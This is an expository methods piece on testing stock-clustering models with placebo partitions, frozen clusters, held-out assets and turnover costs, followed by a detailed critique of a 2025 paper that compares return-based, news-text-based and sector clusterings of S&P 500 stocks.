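The autoregression with one coefficient for all currencies was the other exception. It was as accurate overall as separate autoregressions, but better for 79 currencies and worse for seven, including Nicaragua again. This result is weaker because it appears only with three clusters.

A plot of each currency's average loss difference would have exposed Nicaragua without any clustering. Researchers studying stocks should also plot each company's average loss difference before running k-means on the errors, since a few companies can produce both a significant average and an impressive-looking cluster.

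## Controls that show whether the clusters matter

A clustered model can beat its rival because the assets fall into real groups, but also because it has more factors, updates its loadings more often, or benefits from an undetected artefact. Leave-one-out indices remove the most common artefact. To find out how much of the remaining gain comes from the groups, the researcher has to repeat the test with the groups altered or removed.

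### Random clusters of the same sizes

A placebo partition assigns assets at random to clusters of the same sizes as the real ones. The researcher uses it as follows:

1. At every date on which the model re-clusters, keep the real cluster sizes but shuffle the assets among the clusters.
2. Run the rest of the test unchanged, including the estimation of the loadings, and record the gain over the benchmark.
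3. Repeat 1,000 times with new shuffles.
4. Count the placebo gains that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,001. This is the p-value.

*Is All the Information in the Price?* (2025) uses a single random run as its control, which is too few because the p-value cannot then fall below 0.5. Suppose random partitions raise R² by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the real clusters raise it by 0.9. About 16% of random partitions would do as well as the real clusters, which is weak evidence for the clusters. But a researcher who tried only one random partition would have an 84% chance of seeing the real clusters do better.

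The placebo clusters must be the same sizes as the estimated ones because a leave-one-out index explains more of a stock's variance in a large cluster than in a small one, even in a market with no groups, where all pairs of stocks are equally correlated. Otherwise, the placebo could perform better or worse than the estimated clusters just because the sizes differ.

How long each shuffle lasts also matters. A random partition kept for ten years stays lucky or unlucky throughout, whereas monthly reshuffling averages out the luck and brings the placebo gains closer together. Real clusters fall between these two cases, because many assets stay in the same group from month to month, so monthly shuffles can make the real gain look more exceptional than it is. The researcher can avoid this by swapping the assets' identities once and applying the same swap to the whole history of partitions. If Ford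 takes Pfizer's place, Ford is assigned to Pfizer's real cluster on every date. The placebo clusters then have the same sizes as the real ones and change at the same rate. Assets that enter or leave during the test should swap only with assets that have similar entry and exit dates.

A placebo test doesn't detect every artefact. In the earlier example of 490 calm stocks and ten volatile ones with no group structure, the partition that isolated the volatile stocks appeared to explain 24.8% of the variance. Random partitions of the same sizes would explain only about 2.7%, since they would mostly isolate calm stocks. The original partition would therefore pass the test easily, but only because of own-return inclusion. Shuffling only among stocks of similar volatility would reveal this artefact.

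*Neckpinches in a Positively Curved Market* (2026) uses random groups to test correlations instead of forecasts. It compares each of 29 clusters of Japanese stocks with 2,000 random groups of the same size. Three steelmakers, for example, have an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.39 with other stocks, and fewer than 0.1% of random groups have a larger gap. Steelmakers are a believable group, but even clusters of unrelated stocks can pass this test easily if the correlations come from the same returns used to form the clusters. In the earlier example of 100 unrelated stocks over 60 days, each stock had a correlation of about 0.3 with its closest partner, higher than for about 99% of random pairs. Correlations from a later period would be a better test.

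### Roshka's placebo tests

Roshka ran an unusually full set of these controls on his investment panel, although he did not forecast returns and took his blocks from economic sectors instead of a clustering algorithm. He checked the gain of 0.047 from separate block models by repeating the procedure with 1,000 random partitions that had the same block sizes.

Random blocks lowered R² by 0.004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0065, because fitting a separate model to an arbitrary block adds estimation noise. The best random blocks raised R² by 0.023, about half the 0.047 gain from the real blocks. Eleven of the series are macroeconomic or institutional and behave differently from the firms, so a harder version of the test kept those 11 together and shuffled only the 82 firms. The average gain was 0.001 and the largest was 0.031, still well below the gain from the real blocks.

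Most of the real gain comes from one block, which combines technology and healthcare firms. Without a separate model for that block, the gain falls to 0.013 and is positive in only seven of the ten test years.

Another of his panels shows why the researcher has to measure the average placebo gain rather than assume it is zero. For 146 firms ranked by capital spending relative to assets, he used two alphabetical halves instead of sectors. R² still rose by 0.018 and improved in all ten test years. The alphabet has nothing to do with investment, so real groups cannot explain the gain, though he takes it as a sign that the method also works on panels of only firms. Smaller models may be easier to estimate from five years of quarterly data.

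The 1,000 placebo runs show that the sector blocks are unusual among possible partitions. Because all the runs share the same ten test years, they don't show how much the gain would vary from decade to decade. The main panel also contains only firms that survived to 2025. Better forecasts of investment did not clearly lead to better returns. Using the block models to choose among the 25 technology and healthcare firms did not significantly raise returns over holding all 25 (p = 0.14).

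### Freezing the clusters, the loadings or both

The researcher can also run the test with a frozen partition, estimated once before the evaluation period. If the frozen partition does as well as re-clustering, the updates add nothing. If it does worse, the groups may have changed, or the single estimate may have been poor by chance. Repeating the test with partitions from several earlier windows helps to distinguish these two explanations. A stock that lists later can be assigned to the cluster it most resembles once it has a long enough return history, and stay there.

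Roshka's frozen partition gained 0.050 over 2015–2024 and improved the forecasts in every year. It contained only the seven candidate blocks that had raised R² on average and in at least four of the five test years from 2010 to 2014. But he chose them from the same list of ten as before, so any hindsight in drawing up the list remains.

A re-clustered model usually updates its loadings too, so comparing it with a fully frozen model does not show which update earns the gain. The researcher can separate the two by running all four combinations. When the clusters change but the loadings stay frozen, the researcher rebuilds each new cluster's index over the original estimation window and estimates the loadings there. This table uses invented numbers for the same-day R² with leave-one-out indices:

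| | Loadings frozen | Loadings updated |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters frozen | 25.0% | 27.1% |
| Clusters updated | 25.4% | 27.3% |

Updating the loadings alone adds 2.1 points, and updating the clusters too adds another 0.2. A researcher who ran only the first and last combinations would credit the whole 2.3-point gain to changing clusters. The 0.2-point gain is hard to distinguish from noise. Under the assumptions used earlier for same-day risk models, the expected t-statistic for a single stock would reach 1.96 only after about 5,600 trading days. With 500 stocks whose loss differences have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, it would take about 290 days.

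### Other starts and other lookbacks

K-means results depend on the random starting centres, so the researcher should run the whole test with, say, 50 different seeds and report the median and range. If the range is as wide as the gain over the rival model, the gain depends on the seed. Reporting only the best seed is the same mistake as choosing K on the test period.

Results should also hold at nearby lookbacks. Mattera, Scepi and Kaur (2025), in *Time series clustering for high-dimensional portfolio selection*, clustered 556 US stocks using seven distance measures and combined the cluster portfolios to minimise variance. With the correlation distance, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.074 for a lookback of 120 months and −0.063 for 180 months. The longer lookback left 72 test months instead of 132, so the two figures cover different periods. Over 72 months, a monthly Sharpe ratio has a standard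 error of about 0.12, so the change could easily be due to chance.

A clustered model's advantage can also grow because the model it is compared with gets worse. In Roshka's tests, the clustered model's gain over the global model was 0.047 with five years of training data, 0.053 with three and 0.097 with two. He explains that a short window hurts the global model most because it estimates common factors for all 93 series at once. On a panel of UK and EU firms and macroeconomic series, he chose a three-year window because it gave the largest t-statistic of the four lengths he tried. The gain was 0.017 with that window and 0.008 with five years.

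### Scoring assets that did not build the factors

Leaving each stock out of its own index is enough when factors are simple averages. If the model instead estimates factor returns by regressing all of the day's returns on the loadings, every stock influences every factor, so the researcher has to score assets held out of that regression.

*Enhancing a Risk Model by Adding Transient Statistical Factors* held out a tenth of its 870 large US stocks in this way, repeating the random split 30 times for each day from 2019 to 2023. All the stocks had complete return histories. The paper added seven factors estimated from past returns to a commercial model with 73 factors. The average R² was 0.445 for the commercial model, 0.454 for the extended model, and 0.439 when the seven added factors were random instead.

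Fresher estimates don't explain the gain either. The extended model re-estimates its variances and covariances every day, while the commercial model is monthly. But the random-factor model also re-estimates them every day, and it did worse than the commercial model.

A stricter test removes the 73 original factors from each group of stocks separately, then uses the added factors to predict one group's remaining returns from the other's. If the original factors captured all common movement, the R² could not be above zero on average, but it was 0.013. *The mosaic permutation test* (Spector, Barber and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a related test of whether a factor model leaves correlated residuals, and found correlations among some real-estate stocks that a BlackRock model did not explain.

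To apply the idea to clusters, the researcher can hold out a tenth of each cluster's members and test how well the average return of the rest explains theirs. This loses little precision. In a cluster of 20 stocks with a mutual correlation of 0.3, an index of 18 others explains 26.6% of a stock's variance, and an index of all 19 others explains 26.7%. A stricter version also excludes the held-out stocks from the clustering, then assigns them to the nearest cluster using only past returns. The researcher still needs the placebo, because in a market where all stocks move together, random clusters explain held-out stocks too.

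### What changing membership costs

A comparison of forecast errors leaves out the cost of trading on the clusters. Suppose a portfolio gives equal weight to 11 clusters and equal weight to the stocks within each. One stock moves from a cluster of 20 to a cluster of five. Its weight rises from 0.45% to 1.52%, and the weights of the other 24 stocks in the two clusters also change. The trades add up to 3% of the portfolio.

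Carleo, Congedo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Hierarchical Clustering-Based Portfolio Selection Models*, measured this turnover in four stock markets, re-clustering every month with five linkage rules. With a 250-day lookback, average monthly turnover, counting both purchases and sales, was 27% of the portfolio. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, this turnover would cost about 0.33% of the portfolio a year. A portfolio that gave every stock an equal share of the risk, without clustering, had a monthly turnover of about 4%.

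*Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026) compares a clustered portfolio that reacts to changes in the market's estimated state with a static version. Monthly turnover was 24.58% for the reactive portfolio and 5.41% for the static one. Trading costs were about 0.295% a year for the reactive portfolio, but it lost more through bad timing, often moving into safe assets after prices had fallen and back into riskier ones after much of the rebound.

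Costs can matter even more for strategies that bet on small price gaps between stocks in a cluster. *Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that modest trading costs sharply reduce the profits of one such strategy. To limit these costs, the strategy trades only the top 10% of positions at each rebalancing.

### Steadier clusters

The simplest way to reduce turnover is to use a longer lookback. Carleo and colleagues found lower turnover with 500 days than with 250 in all 20 combinations of market and linkage rule, and average turnover fell from 27% to 18%. Their results do not show whether the longer lookback improved performance, because the two tests must cover different dates. For US stocks in the Dow Jones index, the Sharpe ratio of the equally weighted portfolio fell from 0.043 to 0.035, even though that portfolio uses no lookback.

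Another option is to move a stock only when its correlation with another cluster's index exceeds its correlation with its current one by a set margin. Suppose a stock has a true correlation of 0.5 with each of two cluster indices, and the indices have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Over 250 days, the gap between its two sample correlations has a standard error of about 0.05. If the stock always joined the cluster with the higher sample correlation, it would change clusters about half the time in successive windows that don't overlap. With a margin of 0.1, it would change about 2% of the time. The disadvantage is that the margin also delays justified moves. If a company's business changes and its true correlation with the other index becomes 0.08 higher, the stock would pass the threshold in only about a third of windows.

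The researcher can also average several partitions. *Qlustering for Data Clustering via Network-Based Quantum Transport* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to run the algorithm ten times from random starts and record, for each pair, the share of runs that put the two in the same cluster. *Generalization Performance of Ensemble Clustering* (2025) calls the table of these shares a co-association matrix. Average linkage then produces the final clusters, using one minus the share as the distance. If A and B share a cluster in nine runs and A and C in four, the distances are 0.1 and 0.6. The shares don't depend on how each run numbers its clusters, so the researcher doesn't need to match clusters across runs.

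Averaging ten clustering runs on the same returns reduces only the variation that comes from random starts. Reducing sampling noise requires averaging partitions from different data, such as bootstrap samples of the window or successive dates. The averaged groups can still change over time. In *When market boundaries weaken*, which combines 30 networks at a time, the total number of stable clusters rose over the sample.

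Portfolio rules can limit trading without changing the clusters. Soloviev and Kirsopp (2026), in *Large-Scale Streaming Portfolio Optimization with Pauli Correlation Encoding*, re-cluster every 21 trading days on a 126-day lookback and hold one stock from each cluster, so a small change in cluster membership can force them to replace a whole position. They include trading costs in the score that picks the stock. *Portfolio Optimization under Dynamic Rebalancing via Topological Data Analysis and News Sentiments* keeps high-quality stocks from one window to the next. Rules like these can raise returns on their own by reducing trading costs or keeping past winners, so the placebo portfolios need the same rules.

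## A published comparison of stock clusterings, checked step by step

In September 2025 Bingyang Wang, Grant Johnson, Maria Hybinette and Tucker Balch published *Is All the Information in the Price?*, which compares grouping large US companies by past returns, by the text of their news, and by official sector. They found that groups based on past returns explain stock returns best and took this as support for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information. They re-cluster the companies every week, so most of the problems described in the last few sections could affect their results.

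### The weekly procedure

The sample is the S&P 500 from January 2022 to December 2024. At the end of each week, the researchers:

1. assign every stock to one of 11 clusters, to match the 11 sectors of the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS);
2. average the returns of each cluster's members to make 11 daily indices;
3. regress each stock's daily returns over one month on the indices;
4. use these loadings to calculate the stock's return on each day of the following week, and record the error.

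The return-based clusters group stocks by their correlations over the last 1, 4, 12 or 24 weeks, using k-means or hierarchical clustering. For the text-based clusters, the researchers join each company's press-release headlines for the week, convert the combined text to an embedding of 3,072 numbers with an OpenAI model, and cluster companies with similar embeddings. The comparison also includes official sectors and a random assignment.

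Several of these choices are good. The researchers used the index members and sector labels of each date, which avoids survivorship bias and keeps out later reclassifications. They began in 2022 because the embedding model's training text ends in September 2021, a date OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* confirms. The embeddings therefore can't reflect how the market reacted to the headlines. Every method has 11 clusters, so none has the advantage of extra coefficients, and the random groups show how much any set of 11 indices would explain.

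### What the errors show

The table gives the RMSE of each variant, presumably in percentage points a day. The official sectors had an RMSE of 2.333 and the random groups 2.429.

| Lookback | Returns, hierarchical | Returns, k-means | Text, hierarchical | Text, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.122 | 2.123 | 2.343 | 2.339 |
| 4 weeks | 1.978 | 2.101 | 2.321 | 2.327 |
| 12 weeks | 1.963 | 2.165 | 2.338 | 2.303 |
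| 24 weeks | 2.054 | 2.146 | not reported | 2.301 |

The worst return-based clusters had a lower error (2.165) than the best text-based ones (2.301), so the advantage of return-based clusters does not depend on the choice of variant.

The size of the advantage depends on which return-based variant is used. The paper reports that return-based clusters reduced the error by 15.9% relative to sectors and 14.7% relative to text, but these figures use the best of eight return-based variants. The average return-based variant had an RMSE of 2.08, 11% below sectors and 10% below the average text-based variant.

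The text-based methods and the sectors performed almost equally well. The paper states that all seven text-based methods did better than the sectors, but three had a higher RMSE and two had a higher mean absolute error.

### Explaining returns on the same day

The researchers report "prediction errors," but no step in their procedure forecasts the cluster indices' returns. They therefore appear to multiply each loading by the index's return on the day being scored, which would make this a comparison of risk models.

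The results support this inference. If the researchers had instead used each index's average return over the month that produced the loadings, the forecast would have been the stock's own average return for that month, because a least-squares regression with an intercept passes through the averages of its data. All 17 methods would then have had the same error, whatever their clusters, but the highest error in the study is 24% above the lowest.

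The size of the gap also suggests that the comparison uses same-day returns. An RMSE 15.9% lower means a squared error about 29% lower. That would be an enormous improvement in forecasting daily returns, given that researchers report an R² of about 1% for monthly forecasts. It would be a large but possible difference between two risk models.

### Eleven loadings from one month

Estimating 11 loadings on a month of daily returns multiplies the squared error by about 2.5, according to the earlier formula for the noise from many regressors. Estimation noise would then make up roughly 60% of every method's squared error.

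The study has no benchmark that shows how much this matters. The simplest would be a forecast of zero, whose RMSE is about equal to the volatility of a typical stock. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Dashboard* (2024), the S&P 500 had an annualised volatility of 19% in August 2024, and the correlation among its members was 0.33. The dashboard defines this correlation as the variance of the index divided by the average variance of its members, so the average member had a volatility of √(0.19²/0.33), or 33% a year, which is about 2.1% a day. This is a rough estimate, because it covers one month rather than three years and gives large companies more weight. Still, a forecast of zero could well have had a lower error than the sector model.

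A model with a single market index might have done better than every clustering in the study. Random groups of about 45 stocks all move much like the market, so 11 random indices explain little more than one market index would. Dividing the random groups' squared error by 2.49, the multiplier for 11 regressors, and multiplying by 1.11, the multiplier for one, lowers the RMSE from 2.429 to about 1.6, compared with 1.963 for the best clusters. This estimate assumes normally distributed returns, so the single-index model would still have to be tested. If the estimate is right, a risk manager with one month of data should not use any of the 11-cluster models.

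The noise may not change the ranking, since every method has the same number of loadings, but it probably doesn't affect them all equally. If the market explained a third of an average stock's variance and the noise were proportional, the best return-based clusters would have to explain about 56% of the variance to reach their score. That seems too high, because the 73-factor commercial model described earlier had an R² of 0.445 on held-out stocks.

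Sudden price jumps may be part of the explanation. The 11 random indices are nearly identical, so the regression has to estimate their loadings from small differences between them, which come mostly from news about single companies. If one company's shares jump the following week, its index moves sharply, and badly estimated loadings on that index spread the error to hundreds of other stocks. Return-based clusters differ more from one another, so their loadings should be easier to estimate. A longer regression window could therefore remove some of their advantage.

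### Stocks inside their own indices

The paper describes each index as the average of all the stocks in the cluster and doesn't mention leaving out the stock being explained. If that stock was included, its own return lowered every method's error. With 11 equal-sized clusters and a correlation of 0.3 between stocks in the same cluster, leaving the stock out would raise the squared error by about 4.5%. Most of this would cancel out in a comparison between methods, because including the stock also lowers the errors of the sectors and random groups.

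The greater risk is that hierarchical clustering left some stocks alone in a cluster. Such a stock's index is its own return, so its error the following week is zero. The paper doesn't report the cluster sizes or the linkage rule, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

This is probably not the main explanation. If the gain came from a few volatile stocks with zero error, it would be larger in squared error than in absolute error, but the best return-based clusters had a mean absolute error 18.7% below that of the sectors and an RMSE only 15.9% below. With eleven clusters, at most ten stocks can be alone in a cluster. Even if their errors were three times the average, removing those errors would lower the mean absolute error by only about 6%. The k-means variants, which are less likely to isolate stocks, also beat the sectors, by 7% to 10%.

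Including each stock's own return may still explain part of hierarchical clustering's lead over k-means. At least some of the advantage of return-based clusters over sectors is probably real, because sectors separate some companies whose shares move together. Apple, Alphabet and Amazon, for example, belong to three different sectors.

### Five returns and the best lookback

The one-week lookback has only five daily returns for each stock, so the estimated correlation between two unrelated stocks has a standard error of 0.5. After the algorithm rescales those returns to mean zero and length one, only three free numbers per stock remain for sorting 500 companies. Yet these clusters had an RMSE 9% lower than the sectors did.

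One possible reason is that the researchers regress each stock on all 11 indices, so a stock in the wrong cluster can still have a loading on the right one. The clusters only need to produce indices that capture the main movements of the market, and a rough sorting may be enough. Look-ahead is a less likely reason. If returns from the week being scored had entered the clustering, the one-week lookback should have gained the most. Instead, it did worse than the longer lookbacks under hierarchical clustering and ranked in the middle under k-means.

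The results don't show which lookback is best. Twelve weeks was the best for hierarchical clustering and the worst for k-means. The k-means results differ by only 3%, which could be due to different start dates. If the return data begin in January 2022, as the paper's description of its data suggests, a four-week lookback can be scored from February, but a 24-week lookback can't be scored until the middle of the year. If errors in those 20 weeks were 20% above average, skipping them would lower the 24-week variant's RMSE by about 3%.

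To test significance, the researchers compared the best return-based variant with the best text-based one, using a paired t-test across all stocks and days. They report a p-value of 0, which must be a rounded figure. The test has three problems:

- It uses the same data that determined which variants were best.
- It treats about 375,000 stock-days as independent, although stocks move together.
- It compares "prediction errors", which the paper defines as actual minus predicted returns. Taken literally, the test would detect a difference in average bias and not in accuracy. The researchers may have used squared or absolute errors without saying so.

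A better test would probably still find a significant difference. If the text-based model's extra error is unrelated noise, and the loss differences of any two stocks on the same day have a very high correlation of 0.5, the expected t-statistic for the daily averages is still about 11. Fat tails would lower it, but chance is not a good explanation for a gap this large.

### Whether text and sectors had a fair chance

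The text-based clusters may have done badly because many companies publish few press releases. Even among the largest tenth of US stocks, only 81.5% had a Reuters article in an average month (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026, *The Inefficient Pricing of News*). Press releases are a different source, but a one-week lookback would probably leave many companies without a headline, and *Is All the Information in the Price?* doesn't explain how it assigned those companies to clusters.

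Headlines describe events as well as businesses, so a bank and a retailer that report earnings in the same week may have similar headlines although their shares have little in common. *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used company descriptions instead and found that groups formed from them matched monthly return correlations better than official industry codes did. The result for headlines doesn't rule out clustering on other kinds of text.

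The official classification was at a disadvantage too, because the comparison used only the 11 GICS sectors and none of the three finer levels. Those levels could not have been used in the same regression, since even the next one has 25 industry groups, more than the number of days in the month. *Statistical Industry Classification* compared classifications with several levels and found the opposite in simulated trading, where return-based clusters performed worse than official classifications. It attributes this to the instability of statistical clusters in new data. Both results can be right, because it scored trading strategies instead of same-day errors. It also found that using returns to split large official sub-industries improved performance, which suggests that the two kinds of information are complementary.

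### What follows about market efficiency

Wang and colleagues argue that if prices reflect all public information, no other information can improve on clusters formed from prices. This doesn't follow, because the efficient market hypothesis is about whether public information can predict returns beyond the reward for risk, whereas clusters describe which stocks move together.

Suppose a software company announces that it is buying an oil producer. In an efficient market, its share price adjusts at once and nobody can profit from the news afterwards. But its shares will now move more with those of oil companies, and its past returns don't yet reflect this. A clustering that used the announcement would therefore explain its returns better than one that used only past prices, even though the market was efficient. Conversely, return-based clusters could explain same-day returns best in a market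 where prices took weeks to absorb news.

A test of efficiency has to forecast returns. Didisheim and colleagues forecast them with embeddings of news about individual companies, after removing the part that stock characteristics such as size and industry could predict. The remaining part predicted returns up to 18 months ahead. A portfolio that bought stocks with high forecasts and shorted those with low ones had an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.1 between 1996 and 2022. For companies above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange, which are closer to those in the S&P 500, the ratio was 1.4. They conclude that the market is slow to process news.

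*The Information Content of News Embeddings* disputes that interpretation. With Llama-2 embeddings, news more than three years old still predicted returns, and it is hard to believe that prices respond that slowly. The embeddings may instead identify lasting features of companies, such as their risk, that go with higher or lower average returns. The joint-hypothesis problem arises here because every test of market efficiency also depends on an assumption about what returns investors should expect. Even a successful forecast would therefore not show which explanation is right, and same-day errors are irrelevant to the question.

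The claims seem more cautious in a later version, *When AI Adds No Signal*. Its abstract reports the same 15.9% and 14.7% but omits the sentence that the results support the efficient market hypothesis. It still presents the figures as evidence that prices contain most of the information about short-horizon returns.

### Reruns that would settle the open points

The researchers ran each experiment in under five hours on an ordinary 12-core computer, so anyone with the licensed data could run more tests without much computing power. However, the paper gives no link to code, and some details are unclear. The introduction describes the indices as value-weighted, but the methods section describes them as equal-weighted. The limitations section describes a test of 14 to 18 months, but the results cover three years. The paper also doesn't state whether each week's regression uses indices rebuilt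 from the current members. If the researchers instead joined old indices by cluster number, this would have put both kinds of estimated clusters at a disadvantage to the sectors.

These reruns would help most:

1. **Add a forecast of zero and a single market index, scored on the same dates.** If the market index has a lower error than every clustering, the study has ranked models that are all too large for their data.
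2. **Estimate the loadings on 63 and 252 days as well.** If the gap between returns and sectors shrinks, part of it came from noise. Another option is to use only two regressors, the market and the stock's own cluster. Durnev and colleagues estimated two such loadings from a year of weekly returns, which by the same formula adds only about 6% to the squared error.
3. **Leave each stock out of its own index and report the cluster sizes.** This would show how much of hierarchical clustering's lead over k-means comes from stocks that are nearly alone.
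4. **Replace the single random assignment with many placebo partitions that have the same sizes as the return-based clusters.** The existing random groups may have very different sizes.
5. **Choose the algorithm and lookback on 2022 and 2023, then test them on 2024 with daily average loss differences.** This would give an estimate of the advantage that doesn't come from picking the best of eight variants.
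6. **Forecast the next week's returns using only information available at the end of the current week, with and without the headlines.** Only this rerun would test the claim about short-horizon return information.
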